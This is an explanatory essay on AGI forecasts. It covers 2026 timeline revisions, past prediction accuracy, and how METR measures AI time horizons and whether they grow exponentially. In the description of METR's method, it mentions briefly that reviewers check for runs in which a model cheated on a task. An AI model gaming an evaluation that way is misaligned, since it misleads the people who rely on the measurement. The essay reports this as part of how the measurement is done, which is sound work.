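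By August the dates were slightly earlier still, and the group had a new way of estimating them. It had previously relied on time horizons, but nobody knew how long a task a model would have to complete before it could replace a team of engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. They subtract 1 from uplift and estimate how quickly the result doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5, and two doublings bring it to 2, which means working three times as fast. The group extends this trend to the level expected of an automated coder.

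The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

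The group reached its new date by several methods, which gave results between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those numbers would affect those methods too. The speedup implied by METR's report is also surprising enough to call for caution. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was below 4%.

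The milestone in these revisions changed from AGI to coding and then to research, so they do not track a single date. But they clearly moved earlier, and so did other forecasts. In FutureSearch's comparison, everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The comparison notes that good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will move next. Someone who expects to choose an earlier date in three months already has a reason to choose it now.

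### Other revisions in November 2026

Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, and recently joined the company's board. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. He returned to the podcast on 16 November 2026 as a private citizen and gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026).

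Patel also changed his mind. For a year and a half he had argued that models learn too poorly to do many of the jobs people expect them to take over. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he stands by that criticism of current models but expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI may increasingly improve itself.

Not everyone who read METR's report changed their forecast as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many forecasters were only catching up with evidence that had been available for months, and worries that some are now overreacting.

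A debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil shows how medians can exaggerate a disagreement. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, 13 years earlier. But *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50%. The two agreed that either figure is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

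| Forecaster | What they expect | When they said it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | An internal system he would call AGI | August 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognition | October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Amodei | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2025 | 2027 to 2029, with 70–80% confidence |
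| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2026 | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | Superintelligence | November 2026 | By 2030 |
| Metaculus users | Four conditions, including robotic ability | February 2026 | 50% by 2033 |
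| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task | 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
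| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation | 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

### What limits each group

Predicting an early date for AGI helps company leaders attract investors and recruits, but they also see unreleased models before anyone else does. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than these leaders expect, but perhaps only by a few years. Independent forecasters can also have a stake in their predictions. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants companies to pause development, and an early date makes its case more urgent.

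In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among staff, 59% said AI cuts the time needed for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. The staff's inside knowledge and experience may justify their confidence, but people who doubt AI are also less likely to apply for a job at an AI company. A survey of current employees cannot separate the two explanations.

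Specialists were similarly divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, but participants broadly agreed that AI would gradually do more of the work of developing AI.

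Broad surveys reduce this kind of selection without removing it. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views about AI's risks had little extra reason to respond. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who responded expected machines to match humans at every task sooner than other respondents did. A more representative sample might therefore have produced a slightly earlier date. A larger problem is that publishing a paper about one kind of algorithm does not make someone good at forecasting the whole field.

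Superforecasters are skilled at prediction, but they earned their reputations on events months or a few years away. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, and the skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event that could be decades off. Most superforecasters also have to judge AI progress from what companies choose to publish.

Surveys go out of date quickly too. The review of AGI forecasting published in April 2026 used AI Impacts' 2023 survey as the latest large one, although the project had run another in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey began to go out of date before it closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated this figure at 3.1 hours for an early version of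 Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so its median of 2050 does not reflect the evidence that led Kokotajlo and others to change their forecasts in November. If Mowshowitz is right that some of them overreacted, the panel's next median may change less than their forecasts did.

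## How accurate have past predictions about AI been?

Forecasts of AGI can't be checked until their dates arrive, but many of the predictions people have made about AI over the past seventy years now can be. Researchers and reporters in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much too soon, while most people who made forecasts in 2025 about the next year or two expected too little.

### From the perceptron to the radiologists

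In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in a summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts.

In 1958, the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A version that could read and write was expected to take about a year and cost $100,000. Today's language models, which descend from Rosenblatt's idea, can write fluently, but getting there took about sixty years.

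In 1957, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said he had been misquoted, so the remark is better evidence of what the public was reading than of what he believed.

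AI research has lost funding twice because its results disappointed people. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had "produced the major impact that was then promised", and Britain cut most of its support. The Pentagon's research agency also made cuts soon afterwards. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists.

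Sceptics of the period were more accurate, though not about everything. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the Dartmouth proposal with the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus was broadly right when he argued in 1965 that the field's methods would soon stall, but he also mocked the chess programs of the day and lost to one in 1967.

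These cases are famous because they went wrong. For a more systematic study in 2012, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Even this collection probably leans towards early dates because, as MIRI, the research institute that published the study, has pointed out, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to say so in public.

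Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made one of the best-known failed predictions about AI. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He did not predict that the jobs would vanish by 2021, as critics often claim, but his advice was still bad because hospitals continued to need radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

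### Recent misses by optimists

Elon Musk has missed more than one of his own dates for AI surpassing humans. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of dated forecasts, marks the 2024 prediction as mostly false, with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and the best public model still does worse than a human professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

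Other company leaders have chosen slightly later dates. At Davos in early 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. His company, Anthropic, made this its official position that March, when it told the White House that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this advice and gives reasons to doubt the date, but the forecast has not yet failed.

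Amodei's critics have sometimes called a forecast of his wrong after overstating what he predicted. In 2023, he predicted a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour or so of conversation, and many users would say that it arrived on time. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled the prediction as something that sounded a lot like AGI within two to three years.

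*2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the forecasts about 2025 that it could grade were too optimistic. The errors include a claim that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, and a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge on which the best model scored about 37%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) similarly finds that one of five settled predictions came true. That prediction was a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

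Both collections over-represent people who make striking predictions. The review acknowledges that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect more of AI, and the ledger is meant to record "the loudest public predictions". The collections are good evidence that bold claims on social media are usually premature, but a poor guide to what forecasters in general expected.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months

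A fairer test is to ask many people the same numerical questions in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) used the panel's questions, other surveys and public statements to compare forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel.

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, usually only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule if it refers to Anthropic's own code, where AI's share passed 90% after roughly 15 to 18 months. Musk's dates for superhuman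 AI have not fit it so far, and a rule based on forecasts a few months ahead may not hold for forecasts several years ahead.

The panel's questions included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses problems from programming competitions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts gave AI an even chance of reaching 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI's score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% less than a year later.

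Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, examines an earlier survey of forecasts for 2025, made around the start of that year. In this survey, by contrast, the median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. They were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in software.

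| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Panel's experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | The same |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
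| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey for 2025: 88% by the end of the year | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. The faster trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, and the same pace would take a model from 10% to 20%, but someone who thinks of the first rise as two points will expect only 12%.

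Some developments outpaced his forecasts, but three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

The overall finding calls for some caution. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a result showing that most people underestimated the pace of progress supports the view he is known for. He does report his own misses in detail, and anyone can check the benchmark figures. More importantly, progress on benchmarks is the easiest kind to score, and developers can train models to do well on tasks with clear answers. Few of the panel's questions could capture whether an AI system copes with a vague instruction or a colleague who changes their mind.

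Eighteen months is also a short period, and the misses within it are not independent. If one faster trend lifted scores in both mathematics and programming, forecasters who didn't expect that trend were wrong about both, and counting two separate errors exaggerates how bad their judgement was. Researchers have sometimes predicted well over a longer period. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts that 352 AI researchers had made in 2016 about 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" overall.

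### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about research mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. The previous survey, a year earlier, had put this milestone 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. So the expected date had moved slightly later, if it had moved at all.

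On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Up to 10,000 agents worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer, partly because its question was easier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems by 2040 or substantially help someone to do so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The median date from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that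 question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries.

Some people did foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge "in the next one year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, dismissed a forecast that Schmidt made that July as "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus was badly wrong. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said in June that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute on the institute's prize problems.

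Marcus has been right as well. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the demanding tasks listed in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct. It marks as wrong a forecast by the AI developer Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. McLau's forecast was nine months too early, while the researchers' median was 28 years too late, a difference that a scorecard of only hits and misses doesn't show.

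One of the most accurate early predictions about AI had little evidence behind it. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that computers should surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030, since they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that listeners took this for a joke because he had only two data points, but now describes the estimate as conservative. This one success doesn't make the method reliable, because when many people extrapolate from two data points, some of them will be right by chance.

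### How fast "AI 2027" is coming true

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gives dates for its events. The AI Futures Project compares those dates with when the events actually happened. If the scenario allowed 12 months for a development that took 16, reality moved at 75% of the scenario's pace.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The clearest shortfall was on the software benchmark, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Time horizons grew either at the predicted pace or at about two-thirds of it, depending on whether one uses the corrected version of the group's original graph, which contained an error.

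By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and that alone would raise the average. The method also affects the estimate. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would already have given 75%.

The scenario did less well on politics and institutions. In it, by mid-2026, China's government had brought together the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power for them, and the leading American company had secured itself against sophisticated criminals. Lifland and colleagues judge that neither has happened. They consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

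The group is grading its own predictions, but it publishes them individually, and even its lower figure is a good result for a scenario that many readers considered far-fetched. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) similarly graded eight of the main predictions in an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Three were on track, four were open or too early to judge, and the prediction that open-source models would fade was clearly wrong.

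### Ajeya Cotra's two reviews

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised a forecast seven weeks after making it. In mid-January 2026, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. The trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have been speeding up, Cotra chose 24 hours as her median and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours.

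Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below Cotra's forecast for December, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by then. Even at the older, slower pace, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to more than 30 hours by December, and she now guessed it would exceed 100.

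The measurement was very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the bottom of that range, growth at the old pace would reach only about 15 hours in December, below Cotra's original median. She relied partly on the simpler observation that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours, although it solved only four reliably.

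In August she checked ten other forecasts from January, covering games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics. In each area she had named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reports that AI had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a typical ten-year-old might and got a perfect score at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had also arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, which was one of the 20% tasks, though perhaps not the written paper. It was still very far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.

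Cotra concludes that AI is reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected. Her odds implied that it would reach about five of the ten by the end of December, and by mid-August it had clearly reached two and arguably two more. That is somewhat ahead of schedule, but ten forecasts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

### Why neither record settles the date of AGI

Past failed predictions of AGI are weaker evidence against new forecasts than they seem. We should expect a long list of failed dates whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130, because every predicted date before its arrival will have been wrong.

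Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event when all we know is that it hasn't happened in n years, and we began with no idea how likely it was in any year. The rule puts the chance of it happening within the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). Human-level AI has not arrived in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, so the chance of it arriving in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. This is a poor forecast because it ignores everything known about today's models, but the history of failure alone doesn't put the chance near zero.

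The record does weaken the case for trusting an expert's intuition. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence that such knowledge made predicted dates more accurate. A forecast based on measured trends may also be wrong, but it rests on data of a kind Simon didn't have in 1965, so a critic has to show what is wrong with the measurements or with extending them.

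Recent underestimates give some reason to expect AGI earlier than the surveys suggest. The researchers whose forecast for mathematics was off by 28 years come from the same population that, in surveys, predicted machines able to do every task by 2047, so that date now deserves less weight. But a proof of a famous theorem can be checked, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields. Cotra points out that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She doesn't think their early arrival should automatically raise the odds of the most extreme outcomes.

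Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so the direction of their last error is a weak guide to the next. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected his two errors at the end of 2025. According to a review in Planned Obsolescence, the benchmark scores Cotra predicted in December 2024 for the following year were somewhat too high, but her software forecast for 2026 proved too low within weeks.

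## Is AI capability growing exponentially?

Benjamin Todd and Ajeya Cotra both underestimated parts of AI's progress because they misjudged how fast a trend was rising. Whether such a trend is exponential depends on what is measured. The length of software tasks that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, although the current growth rate is uncertain. Researchers have no agreed scale for checking whether capability in general is growing exponentially.

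### Exponential growth and its lookalikes

A quantity H grows exponentially when it follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start and d is the doubling time. If a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14 and eight after 21. It grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. With a doubling time of 105 days, the yearly factor is 2^(365/105), or about 11. Over three years, the time horizon grows about 35-fold at the slower rate and about 1,400-fold at the faster one, so an error in the doubling time affects longer forecasts more.

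Linear growth adds the same amount in each period instead of multiplying. A horizon that gained an hour every seven months would go from one hour to two, then three, then four.

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 70 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so growth of this kind must eventually stop, but it could describe AI for a while if models speed up their own improvement.

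An S-curve starts like exponential growth and then levels off below a ceiling, L:

H(t) = L / (1 + (L/H₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

While H is far below L, this formula gives almost the same values as the exponential one. Each curve in the table starts at one hour, and the results are in hours.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
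| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five doublings, the exponential curve and the S-curve are within about 3% of each other, and no existing test of AI is precise enough to tell them apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, gives one reason for not fitting an S-curve, which is that tiny changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. METR also saw no sign that growth was slowing. That is a good reason to use the exponential curve for now, but it is not evidence that growth has no ceiling.

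### Inputs and outputs

Compute and spending are inputs to AI development, and companies can increase them exponentially without getting exponential growth in what the models can do.

Scaling laws describe one link between compute and capability. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text fell by a constant proportion, about 11% by their figures, with each tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should spend more of their compute on extra training data and less on making the model bigger than Kaplan's team had recommended, but the general pattern held.

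The historical scaling laws link exponential growth in compute to a slow, regular fall in a model's error at predicting the next word. They don't predict which abilities the model gains as that error falls. An 11% improvement might make no difference to a user, or it might enable the model to do arithmetic.

Revenue is closer to an output, because customers pay for what models do for them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, Todd called revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eight times a year in early 2026.

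Those figures may look faster than exponential only because they combine companies growing at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold. Their total grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

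### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. The paper's chart became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

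The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a model in five steps.

1. METR times people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for one hour and four hours is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR relies on an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks without usable timings.
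2. METR runs the model. The model gets tools and works alone, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR now makes six attempts at each task, compared with around eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the time T that the task takes a person: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ T. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer.
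4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. At 50% the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ T = α/β. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with T in minutes, log₂ T is 7 and the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, which gives a horizon of only 26 minutes.
5. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, and its slope gives the doubling time.

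Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so the exponential trend comes from the data rather than from the method. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than exponentially.

The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as saying that people read too much into the graph. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project and may need two hours for something a colleague could do in far less.

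### The measured rate and its uncertainty

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different doubling times depending on which models it includes.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A doubling time of 105 days falls between the values in the last two rows. The shorter periods include fewer models, so their rates are less certain. For models released since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of roughly five to 11 times a year.

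The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With its previous set of 170 tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend between them steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every 105 days and about two years if they double every seven months.

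The intervals are this wide partly because few of the tasks are long. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The best models also now succeed at most of the tasks, and to find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. According to Todd, the longest task takes 30 hours, so any figure above that is an extrapolation.

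When METR added the early version of Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described that model as the last point on the chart.

The human timings add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in these timings. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

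If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

### Why a straight line can be steady or exponential

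The same data can show both exponential growth in time horizons and steady progress. Plotted in hours, the curve gets steeper over time, but on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line because the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

Indexes that combine many benchmarks raise the same difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model an ability score based on which tests it passes and how hard they are. Suppose each year's new model scores the same number of points higher than the last, and each gain multiplies the odds of answering a certain question correctly by nine. If the odds start at 1:9, they rise to 1:1, then 9:1 and 81:1, which means the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 50%, then 90% and about 99%. The ability score rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the percentage follows an S-curve.

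Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can settle whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. No such scale exists for AI. Lewis accepts that benchmarks rank models in roughly the right order, but they don't measure how much better one model is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in capability, or vice versa.

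This objection applies only partly to time horizons. Hours are a real unit, so it is meaningful to say that one horizon is twice as long as another. But Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete does not, without further argument, show that its intelligence is growing exponentially.

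### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Even without a perfect scale, researchers can test whether a measure is rising faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

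Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Others allowed a change of slope at some date, separate lines for two kinds of model, or various degrees of continuous acceleration. Because the horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to them represents exponential growth, and any upward bend means the doubling time has shortened.

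A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict new data badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to models released up to a certain date and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test.

Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on these three. Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, first appeared in 2024. They brought a one-off jump in scores, and scores then rose two to three times as fast.

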